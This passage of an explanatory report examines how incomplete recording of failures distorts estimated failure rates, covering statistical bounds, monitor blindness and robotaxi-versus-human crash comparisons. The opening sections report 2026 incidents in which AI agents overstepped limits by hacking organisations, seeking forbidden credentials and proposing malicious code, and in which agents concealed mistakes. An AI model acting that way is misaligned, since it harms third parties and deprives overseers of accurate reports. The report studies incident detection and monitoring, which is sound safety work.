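OpenAI's count also grew as the company looked further. Its first disclosure in July concerned Hugging Face. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that by early August the company had acknowledged that its models had also hacked four other organisations. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that it disclosed six more on 16 September. Most of these were of a different kind, in which models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they were not supposed to use, or uploaded files to public websites. The earliest had happened the previous October, 11 months before the public heard of it.

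A chart of these incidents by date of disclosure would be almost empty until July 2026 and then rise steeply, as if AI models had suddenly become dangerous that summer. A chart of the same incidents by date of occurrence would start in October 2025 and include incidents in January and April. It would still undercount incidents in the earlier months if developers had kept fewer transcripts from then or searched them less thoroughly. More capable models may well have caused some of the increase, but readers can't tell from the disclosure dates alone.

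The same announcement introduced a procedure that will probably raise OpenAI's count further. Any employee can now flag a suspected case. The company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other organisations take longer. OpenAI says it will lean towards disclosure even when it is unsure whether an incident matters. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Each developer therefore decides for itself which incidents to disclose.

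Outsiders found cases that the developers had not made public. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that on 25 September OpenAI disclosed unexpected activity by its agents on Securities and Exchange Commission websites and with Census Bureau data. The agents had read only public information, and OpenAI found no sign of a compromise. The same day, Transluce, an independent research lab, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce came across traces of the agents' activity on the open web. It also found activity aimed at other federal and state agencies, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI.

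Developers and outsiders miss different incidents. A developer can read its models' transcripts but may overlook the important ones, as Anthropic did in July. Outsiders can find only the traces that agents leave on the public web, and may be unable to tell whose agents left them. OpenAI also pointed out that notifying an organisation of unexpected activity does not mean that a security incident took place. A count of notifications would therefore be higher than a count of breaches.

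### A small set of runs, reviewed in full

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had far fewer transcripts to examine. Its *Incident Report* concerns a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the agent's activity, and they soon found one run in which it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, so it went undetected for at most three days.

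After the alert led staff to one run, AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and manual analysis by experts, though a person may not have read every run in full. The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Without it, the record might have contained only the run that the alert led staff to.

Nine of the ten runs used Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these were nine of 43 runs with that model, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs were not fully independent: one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Even so, 21% is a real estimate of a failure rate under stated conditions, because AISI knew how many runs there were and reviewed them all.

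That rate is about 5,000 times the 4.3 per 100,000 from Anthropic's July search, but the two figures were produced under different conditions and criteria, so the gap does not mean that Anthropic overlooked thousands of intrusions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI also counted actions that went beyond the scope of the test whether or not they succeeded, while Anthropic counted only cases in which a model had got into somebody else's systems. The most serious attempts in AISI's test failed, so Anthropic's criterion would have excluded them.

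Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. If evaluators dismissed every case in which a model reasoned this way, the count would shrink further, losing many of the events that the review uncovered. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

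The developers' own records might not have contained any of this. OpenAI learned from AISI on 3 August that one of its models was involved. The next day, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two independent testers, including AISI, had found more cases.

AISI's earlier tests had not received the same scrutiny. The institute acknowledged that its monitoring was not designed to watch agents during a test, and in August it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. Tests not yet audited have no known incidents because no one has looked for them.

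## What few or no reported failures say about the failure rate

Most real records fall between a complete count of failures and no search for them. If the ascertainment probability, a, is known, elementary probability is enough to calculate how much to discount these records. Uncertainty about a weakens them as evidence of the failure rate more than a low value of a does.

### Why the count cannot separate a from p

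Suppose that each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others, and that each failure enters the count with probability a. Any given use then adds a failure to the count with probability a × p. The number of counted failures in n uses follows the binomial distribution, just as it would with complete counting, but with ap in place of p:

P(k counted failures) = C(n, k) × (ap)ᵏ × (1 − ap)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

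Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k uses out of n. The two unknowns appear only as a product, so the 20 reports in the earlier example could not determine the true failure rate. Systems with the same product have the same distribution of counts, not just the same average, so no statistic computed from the counts can distinguish them, even with more data of the same kind.

Littlewood and Strigini (1997) addressed the same problem in software testing. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, they define the "coverage" of an oracle as the probability that it rejects a test run, given that the run was a failure. Coverage plays the same role in a test as *a* does in the field, and they correct for it by replacing the failure probability with coverage times failure probability throughout the formulas.

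They also explain why coverage falls short of 1. An oracle may observe only part of what the software does, contain mistakes, or check a condition that correct output must meet but wrong output can meet too. For example, a tester can check a sorting program by confirming that its output is in order, but a program that loses an item from the list will still pass.

### The corrected zero-failure bound

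With incomplete counting, the chance of an empty record after n uses is (1 − ap)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/(na)

If the ascertainment probability is a, n uses without a report give only as much evidence as n × a fully observed uses without a failure. If people use a system 30,000 times without a report, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 when a is 1. When a is 0.06, the median in the studies of drug reactions, the 30,000 uses are equivalent to 1,800 fully observed uses, and the bound is about 1 in 600.

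A few reports change the calculation less than one might expect. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 for one report and 7.8 for three. For 30,000 uses, the 95% upper bounds are:

| Reports | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.06 | a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 63 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 39 |

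Three reports from a fully observed system are much better evidence of safety than no reports from a system where a = 0.06. A buyer who chose the product with fewer complaints would get the one with weaker evidence of safety.

More use can make up for a low a, but the extra use can take a long time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even if testers recognised every failure, they would have to run a single copy for more than a million years, on average, to see one. If they recognised only a tenth of the failures, they would need ten times as long. A popular chatbot, however, may get another 30,000 uses in minutes, so if its developer knew that a was 0.06, correcting for it would be little trouble.

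### Why confidence can hit a ceiling

Developers rarely know a, and more uses do not reduce their uncertainty about it. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight studied a version of this problem in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (1992), published in a journal as *The effect of imperfect error detection on reliability assessment via life testing* (1994). In life testing, engineers run software on many test cases and use the number of observed failures, even if it is zero, to put an upper bound on the failure probability.

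Ammann and colleagues found, unsurprisingly, that the usual analysis gives too much confidence in the bound if some failures go unobserved. They also found that imperfect detection does not necessarily prevent testers from reaching the very low bounds that critical systems require. But testers cannot always be as confident in a bound as they would like unless they make very strong assumptions about how detection works. Ammann and colleagues thought that such assumptions would seldom hold in practice, and concluded that life testing is probably useful only where nobody needs very high confidence.

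A simplified example shows how both findings can be true. Imagine two monitoring systems, each of which catches 90% of failures on average. With monitor A, every failure has its own separate 90% chance of being caught. With monitor B, there is a 90% chance that it works perfectly and a 10% chance that it is blind to the relevant failures and misses them all. The probability that an unsafe system, failing at exactly the safety limit p0, gets through n uses with a clean record is

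- monitor A: (1 − 0.9 × p0)ⁿ
- monitor B: 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − p0)ⁿ

With a safety limit of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 uses, these probabilities are about 7% for monitor A and 14% for monitor B. After 10,000 uses, A's has fallen to about 0.01%, while B's is 10% and will still be 10% after a billion uses. The confidence that a clean record provides is 1 minus this probability, so monitor B can never support more than 90% confidence. With enough uses, though, it can support 90% confidence in a very strict limit, such as a p0 of one in a million.

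Monitor A's misses are independent of each other, so they average out, while monitor B's all have the same cause. Shared causes like this are common in practice. The link to a complaints form may be broken, or the instructions for an automatic grader may omit the kind of failure that matters. Anthropic's July search skipped a whole set of transcripts, so it would have missed the fourth intrusion however many times the company repeated it.

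A grader that resembles the system it checks is a particular worry. Littlewood and Strigini discuss testers who write a second version of a program and compare the two outputs. If both versions make the same mistake, the outputs match and the testers miss it. An AI model that grades another model's answers could miss shared mistakes in the same way. bshastry (2026), in *A Green Checkmark Is an Agreed-Upon Guess*, a blog post on software testing, makes the general point that a passing test doesn't prove correctness.

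A 95% confidence claim allows a 5% chance of error, which has to cover both the chance that the monitor is blind to failures and the chance that few or none occurred by luck. So the claim is impossible if the chance of blindness is 5% or more. At 2%, the claim requires about 16% more uses than it would with perfect detection, and at 4.9% it requires more than twice as many. When the chance of blindness is close to 5%, a developer therefore gains far more from checking that the monitor works than from waiting for more uses.

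The problem can arise even when the reporting process can catch some failures. Suppose a is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, and an analyst puts the average, 0.1, into the corrected bound. The result is 30/n, supposedly at 95% confidence. But a system with that failure rate would have a 37% chance of a clean record instead of 5%, because if a is 0.01, the record would usually be clean. More uses would eventually help in this case, but only if the analyst used 0.01 instead of the average.

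### When a clean record casts doubt on the detector

A 90% ceiling is slightly too low, because a system can be safe even if detection misses every failure, and there may be other reasons to think it is safe. Suppose there are 100 systems, half of which never fail and half of which fail once in 1,000 uses. Detection works for 90 of them and misses every failure in the other ten, and half of each group is safe. After very long use, detection has exposed the 45 unsafe systems in the first group. The remaining 55 systems have clean records and 50 of them are safe, so the probability that a system with a clean record is safe is about 91%. The extra percentage point comes from the prior belief that half of all systems are safe, not from the record.

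The share of systems with blind detection has risen from 10% to 18% (10 of the remaining 55). A clean record is some evidence both that a system is safe and that its detector doesn't work.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model this conflict using an expert's beliefs. They assume that a correct oracle spots every failure and a faulty one spots none, which they describe as deliberately conservative. In one of their examples, the expert is 80% sure that the oracle is correct. After 4,602 tests without a failure, the expert still has 7.4% doubt that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. With a perfect oracle and otherwise the same beliefs, their formula gives a doubt of about 0.07%. Further tests without a failure would not reduce the expert's 7.4% doubt, which approaches about 8.4% as the number of tests grows without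 limit.

In a more extreme example, the expert begins 99.6% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but is only 66.8% confident after 17,921 tests without a failure. The assumed beliefs imply a failure rate of around 4 in 10,000, which is within the limit but should have produced about seven failures. When none occurs, the expert begins to suspect the oracle, and the probability that it is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. The expert associates a faulty oracle with a faulty specification, and a faulty specification with an unreliable system, so doubt about the oracle lowers confidence in the system.

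Littlewood and Wright found such cases by searching numerically for surprising results, and they do not claim that real experts hold beliefs like these. The reversal also cannot occur for every claim. In their model, a clean test never lowers confidence that a system is perfect, because a perfect system would produce a clean test whether or not the oracle worked. Still, a developer who expected about seven complaints in a month and received none should check that the complaints form works before concluding that the system fails less often than expected.

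### Failures that differ in visibility

So far a has been the same for every failure. In reality a crash is far more likely to enter the record than a plausible wrong answer, and the mixture can make a count of reports badly misleading. Suppose that a system has loud failures once in 10,000 uses and silent ones once in 1,000:

| Kind of failure | Failures per million uses | a | Reports per million uses |
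|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Silent | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Both | 1,100 | 0.09 | 100 |

If the developer removes every loud failure, reports fall by 90%, from 100 to 10, but failures fall by only 9%, from 1,100 to 1,000. If the developer instead halves the silent failures, failures fall by 45%, but reports fall only from 100 to 95. Nobody would notice that drop in reports, because a count of about 100 varies by ten or so by chance.

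Measuring a, the share of failures that are reported, and using it to correct later counts doesn't work if a changes. If an analyst had measured a at 9% before the repairs, applying that figure to the ten remaining reports would give an estimate of 110 failures per million uses, when the true number is 1,000. The repairs lowered a to 1% because they removed the failures that people could see.

This tends to happen whenever engineers work from reports. Littlewood and Strigini note that one attraction of testing software on realistic inputs is that it tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. With incomplete counting, the faults that surface first are those with the highest a × p. In the example, silent failures are ten times as frequent as loud ones but generate a ninth as many reports. As engineers fix the reported faults, the remaining failures are increasingly the kind that nobody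 reports. Littlewood and Strigini allow for such a link by letting coverage vary with the failure rate in their formulas, but the analyst then has to know how it varies.

The developer may still have been right to fix the loud failures first. If each loud failure does more than ten times as much harm as a silent one, the 100 loud failures cause more harm in total than the 1,000 silent ones. But the developer would be wrong to announce that the system had become ten times safer.

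The zero-failure bound is also weaker when some kinds of failure are less visible than others. A bound on all failures together must use the lowest a of any kind of failure that could occur, unless something else limits how many failures of that kind occur. After 30,000 uses without a report, the average a of 0.09 gives a bound of about 1 in 900, but if all the failures might be silent, the bound is 1 in 100.

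### The argument from few reports to safety

People often move from "nobody has reported a problem" to "the system is safe" in a single step. Written out in full for a record with no reports, a valid version of the argument runs as follows:

1. People have used the system n times, and the record contains no failures.
2. Those uses resemble the ones that the safety claim covers.
3. Every kind of failure that the claim covers had at least probability a of entering the record, and no single cause could have hidden them all.
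4. If the failure rate were at the safety limit p0 or above, the record would therefore contain at least n × a × p0 failures on average.
5. That average is at least three, so an unsafe system would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record.
6. So, with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below p0.

Steps 4 to 6 are arithmetic. Premise 1 needs a reliable count of uses, and premise 2 fails when the system, its users or their tasks change. People usually leave out premise 3, but without it a clean record puts no upper limit on the failure rate.

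A reviewer doesn't need to know a exactly to accept premise 3. Steps 4 and 5 require only that

a ≥ 3/(n × p0)

A million uses without a reported failure are enough to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 uses if a, the share of failures that get reported, is at least 3%. With 100 million uses, a only has to be at least 0.03%. A very large record can therefore rule out common failures even when very few failures are reported, provided that no kind of failure is completely invisible. This is the strongest argument for relying on a record with few or no reports, and it is reasonable for failures that users can recognise.

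The argument fails when the record is too short to support the claim, even if every failure is observed. Suppose the claim is that a catastrophe happens in fewer than one use in 100 million, and the record covers 100 million uses. The same inequality then requires a to be 3, but a is a probability and can't exceed 1.

### Are serious failures always noticed?

Some may argue that small errors go unreported but that everyone would hear about a serious one. If so, *a* would be close to 1 for serious failures, and the earlier corrections would barely change their estimated rate.

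In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses the case to show how quickly an automated system can do harm. The failure was also hard to miss, because the loss was immediate and enormous, fell on the firm that ran the software, and appeared in figures that a trading firm watches all day. There is some evidence from medicine that serious failures are more likely to be reported, since general practitioners reported a larger share of serious drug reactions than of reactions overall.

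But there is strong evidence that failures can go unreported or unnoticed. Hospital staff reported only two of the 18 most serious events in the American study of patient harm, and some of the AI intrusions of 2026 went unnoticed for months even though the developer had stored the transcripts. Famous disasters are also a biased sample because they include only disasters that people noticed.

People can notice serious harm and still blame the wrong cause. In the British Post Office scandal, prosecutors charged hundreds of branch managers over missing money when the accounting software was unreliable. Everyone involved knew that something serious had happened, but the courts treated it as theft, so the detection probability, d, was low despite the obvious harm. The belief that computer errors are easy to notice has also appeared in legal writing. Shape of Code (2020), a blog on software engineering,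 quotes a text on computer evidence that says most computer error is "either immediately detectable" or due to faulty input. The blogger says this is obvious nonsense to anyone who works in software development.

Knight Capital's failure was visible because the loss was fast and concentrated. A serious failure can lack both features, as in the earlier example of the biased credit-scoring model. So a should be high for failures that cause large, sudden, measurable losses to someone who knows the system was involved, but not necessarily for every severe failure.

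Serious harm may also be rare because people are catching failures in time. Srivastava and Sah split the expected loss from an automated system into three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the average size of the harm. The second factor depends on how much the system does without human approval. Suppose reviewers stop 95% of a system's failures before they do harm but keep no record of them, and every harmful failure is reported. The record then includes all the harmful failures but only 5% of all failures. If the operator reads the short record as proof that the reviewers are unnecessary and removes them, harm will increase twentyfold with no change in the system's failure rate.

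### What a range for a can still establish

Often, analysts can defend only a range, such as "between 1% and 10% of failures are reported". Economists handle such ranges with partial identification, a method associated with Charles Manski. The analyst reports every value that fits both the data and the assumptions, rather than a single estimate. Srivastava and Sah suggest applying Manski's bounds to incident databases.

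For failure rates the calculation is short. If a lies between a low value, a_L, and a high value, a_H, then

reported rate / a_H ≤ p ≤ reported rate / a_L

In the earlier example of 20 reports in a million uses, if a is between 0.01 and 0.1, the failure rate is between 200 and 2,000 per million. Chance variation in the number of reports widens this range. The 95% confidence interval for the reported rate was roughly 12 to 31 per million, so the failure rate could be from 120 to 3,100 per million.

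That is a wide range, but it can still settle some questions:

| Claimed safety limit | Limit per million uses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Refuted: even the lowest possible rate is above the limit |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Undecided |
| 1 in 200 | 5,000 | Supported: even the highest possible rate is below the limit |

More use would narrow the range only a little. With 200 reports in ten million uses, the range would be about 170 to 2,300 failures per million uses. However many more uses there were, the top of the range would still be at least ten times the bottom, because the range for a is that wide. Someone would have to learn more about a to decide whether the failure rate is within the limit of 1 in 1,000.

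The lower end of the range requires only that the reports are genuine. Because a can't exceed 1, the true failure rate can't be lower than the expected reported rate, so a large number of confirmed reports can show that a system is unsafe even if nobody knows anything about a. The upper end depends on a_L. If nobody can rule out that a is close to zero, the record sets no useful upper limit, however many uses it covers, so reports alone can't show that a system is safe.

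A developer in that position can still make a narrower claim. Suppose there is good evidence that at least 90% of crashes enter the record, but no evidence about what share of wrong answers do. After 30,000 uses without a report of either, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the system crashes in fewer than about one use in 9,000. The developer can't use the same record to set any limit on the rate of wrong answers.

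## Comparing failure rates that were recorded differently

A developer who does not know a system's failure rate may still hope to show that it fails less often than its predecessor or the people it replaces. Two incomplete records can support such a comparison if they omit the same share of failures.

Let the two systems have failure rates p₁ and p₂ and ascertainment probabilities a₁ and a₂. Dividing one expected reported rate by the other gives

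reported ratio = (a₁ × p₁) / (a₂ × p₂) = (p₁ / p₂) × (a₁ / a₂)

If both records contain 30% of failures, the last factor is 1 and the reported ratio equals the true one. Under-reporting then costs only precision, because there are fewer reports to compare. (It still shrinks the difference between the rates. If the systems fail 100 and 50 times per million uses, the reports show 30 and 15, so the gap falls from 50 to 15.)

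Differential ascertainment means that a₁ and a₂ differ. Suppose an AI driver and human drivers crash equally often, but the record includes 95% of the AI's crashes and 40% of the humans'. The AI then appears to crash 0.95/0.40 ≈ 2.4 times as often. It would have to crash 58% less often than humans to look equally safe. If the percentages were swapped and the true rates were still equal, the AI would appear to crash 58% less often than humans. Data from more driving wouldn't correct either error.

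### How crashes get reported

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order covers two technologies. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving under certain conditions. "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Companies may have to report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

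Earlier versions of the order required robotaxi companies to report any crash that caused any property damage. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs for three years from the date it was issued, in April 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The five-day deadline also applies to tow-away crashes involving automated driving systems.

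Companies report less serious robotaxi crashes monthly. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, these are crashes with expected damage above $1,000, and crashes with less damage in which the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or hit something else. Companies have a strong reason to report, since failing to do so can bring a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day. They also have the means, because robotaxis carry cameras and other sensors that record what happened.

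Human drivers don't have to report every crash to the police. The damage threshold for reporting varies by state. It is $1,000 in California and Texas, and was $300 in Arizona. Many drivers also keep quiet about crashes above the threshold, for instance to avoid higher insurance premiums, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

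Estimates of the share of crashes that go unreported differ. Waymo, citing a 2023 NHTSA report by Blincoe and colleagues, puts the share for property-damage crashes at 60% in one place on its safety page and 69.7% in another. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* found that about 30% of all crashes went unreported, most of them involving only property damage. A similar survey in 1981 had found 47%.

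Estimates of how many human crashes go unreported differ enough that the choice of estimate can change whether robotaxis or human drivers appear safer. Suppose a robotaxi fleet's reported crash rate is twice that of human drivers, and its operator records 95% of its crashes. The fleet's true crash rate is 47% higher than the human rate if 30% of human crashes go unreported, but 36% lower if 69.7% do.

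### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo avoids most of this uncertainty by leaving minor crashes out of its main results. It compares its cars with human drivers on more serious outcomes, using police records from the places where it operates and its own reports to NHTSA. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Share of human crashes assumed unreported |
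|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 32% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | None |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | None |

The 32% adjustment raises the human injury rate by almost half, but without it Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower. The airbag comparison uses no adjustment. For differences in recording to explain that result, Waymo would have to be recording fewer than one in five of its airbag crashes, even if the police recorded every human one. That is hard to believe of a company with sensors on every car and a legal duty to report. The police probably miss some human airbag crashes, in which case Waymo's true advantage is larger.

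The result for serious injuries is less certain. The published figures imply about three serious-injury crashes for Waymo, against 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo confirms severity from police reports, and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. If three more serious-injury crashes were among the unknown cases, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

To correct the mismatch, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed robotaxi crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

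Waymo's cars had 372 crashes on public roads in about 50 million driverless miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a raw comparison would make Waymo look 1.8 times as dangerous. Counting only the 64 Waymo crashes that passed the reasonable-person test lowers its rate to 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human figure.

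The test is subjective, and the companies wrote the descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to more reports and found that the descriptions often leave out relevant facts. The model judged 17.9% of crashes in which an airbag deployed too minor to report because their descriptions never mentioned the airbag, although a separate field on the form recorded it. Teoh and colleagues guarded against that error by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment as reportable, and they counted every "maybe" against the robotaxis.

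### What the critics dispute

Under-reporting is only one reason why the choice of human benchmark matters. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Adjusting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this fivefold difference. Much of the rest is probably due to location, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area.

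Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, which is 90% below the first benchmark and 47% below the second. The second comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's count includes alleged minor injuries that the police might never have heard about. The 90% figure depends on a model of where crashes happen as well as on a count of them.

*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an insurers' association, still lacks credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of automated vehicles' losses. Claims data could help with the problem that crashes may be recorded more completely for one kind of driver than another, because someone whose car is hit has much the same reason to claim whoever was driving the other car. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that found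 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. However, Waymo took part in that study, and 25 million miles is less than a tenth of the distance its driverless cars had covered by June 2026.

Only Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail for these comparisons, and NHTSA does not require other robotaxi companies to do so. IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but says the present data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

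Researchers who lack matching data may compare different things. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses and software anomalies, while the miles came only from California. The paper warns about both problems.

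Comparisons can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. Waymo points out that US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so the comparable human figure is 3.3. If the fleet's rate were compared with 1.9 instead, a fleet with an average human record would look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as human drivers.

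### Records that make the AI look safer

An automated system's record can also be the less complete one, as with Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla learns of many crashes from data that its cars send over the mobile network. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA's report on its Autopilot investigation, found that Tesla was unaware of some Autopilot crashes, even severe ones. A car could send crash data only if it had a signal and its antenna survived. Tesla received data mainly from crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tightener or a similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment.

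If Tesla's record contained 18% of the crashes that the police hear about, and someone compared it with all police-reported human crashes, Autopilot would look more than five times as safe as human drivers even if it were only equally safe. Counting only crashes in which airbags deployed, for both Autopilot and human drivers, would remove most of the error. The comparison would still omit crashes that destroyed the car's antenna, which are probably among the worst.

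The data links that can make Tesla look too safe in comparisons with human drivers can also make it look too dangerous in comparisons with other carmakers. The trade site Electrek found over 2,300 driver-assistance crashes reported by Tesla and 55 by General Motors, the next highest. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to tell them about a crash, and customers may not report it or may not mention that the automation was on. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone, and that the counts are not adjusted for how many cars each company has on the road or how far they drive.

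For this reason, NHTSA based its finding against Autopilot on what happened in individual crashes, not on a simple comparison of counts. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the impact. That is good evidence that Autopilot failed to keep drivers attentive, whatever share of its crashes Tesla knew about.

A crash report can also omit the most important details. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and then dragged her. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Those reports were enough to count the crash, but anyone using them to judge its severity would have underestimated it.

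An analyst can miss honestly reported crashes when companies fill in the same form differently. NHTSA's form has a field for who was driving. Jang found that Waymo entered "none" for driverless trips, while Cruise entered "remote". A search for "none" between 2021 and 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Including "remote" raises the number from other companies to 121. A researcher who used the narrower search would conclude that Cruise had no driverless crashes.

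Some dangerous driving never enters a crash record because nobody gets hit. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, said that cameras on its school buses had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing while the buses were stopped. Even a complete crash count would have included none of these events. Such cameras film every passing vehicle, whoever is driving, so they could in principle support a fair comparison with human drivers if it were also known how often each group encountered a stopped bus.

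### When better monitoring looks like worse safety

The same formula applies to one system at two different times:

new reported rate / old reported rate = (new p / old p) × (new a / old a)

Suppose a chatbot's developer reduces failures by 30% and, in the same month, moves the complaint button from a menu to below every reply, which doubles the share of failures that users report. The reported failure rate rises by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4), although the product has improved. Publicity can also raise the reported rate, as it did with some drugs, and so can a new reporting law.

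A change in reporting rules can also hide a rise in failures. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor robotaxi crashes, which removed some crashes from the count. If the new rule halved the share of crashes that were reported while the true crash rate rose by 30%, the reported rate would fall by 35%. A chart that covers the periods before and after June 2025 without marking the change is therefore misleading.

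Totals depend on a third factor, the amount of use. In Teoh and colleagues' data, robotaxi crashes rose 62%, from 224 in 2023 to 362 in 2024, while the number that a reasonable person might have reported to the police fell from 67 to 61. Waymo drove much further in 2024. Cruise, whose crashes were more often serious enough to report, had stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, but that drop could be due to chance.

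A developer that keeps its logs can distinguish better monitoring from worse performance by running the new monitor on both last year's logs and this year's. If the monitor finds 300 failures per million uses in the old logs and 210 in the new ones, the failure rate has probably fallen by 30%, even if complaints rose. This comparison requires the monitor to be equally good at finding failures in both years. A monitor designed around this year's failures may miss last year's.

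Without old logs, comparing mild and severe failures can help show whether better monitoring caused an increase. Better monitoring mostly adds failures that used to go unnoticed, and these tend to be mild, so reports of mild failures should increase more than reports of severe ones. If the record already contained 90% of severe failures, perfect monitoring could raise their reported rate by at most about 11%. A 40% rise in severe failures per use would need another explanation, such as a worse product or riskier uses.

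### Choosing outcomes that both sides record

That limit is also the reason to compare serious outcomes. If both records contain at least 90% of some kind of failure, a₁/a₂ must lie between 0.9 and 1.11, so under-reporting can distort the comparison by at most 11%. If each record is only known to contain at least 10%, the distortion could be up to tenfold in either direction.

For cars, airbag deployment is a good outcome to compare because the airbag fires in response to the impact, whether a person or a computer is driving, and a deployment is expensive and hard to overlook. No one has estimated how many airbag crashes involving human drivers go unreported, but the share is probably much smaller than for crashes that only dent a bumper.

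Injury rates are harder to compare, because someone has to say that they are hurt and the police have to hear about it. Robotaxis may also be empty, as were about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable. Jang compared more severe crashes and found injuries in 28% of those involving driverless cars, against 66% for human drivers. When the driverless cars had people in them, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

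If injuries fell because fewer people were in the car, that is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the computer drives better. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys have fallen by about as much as injuries.

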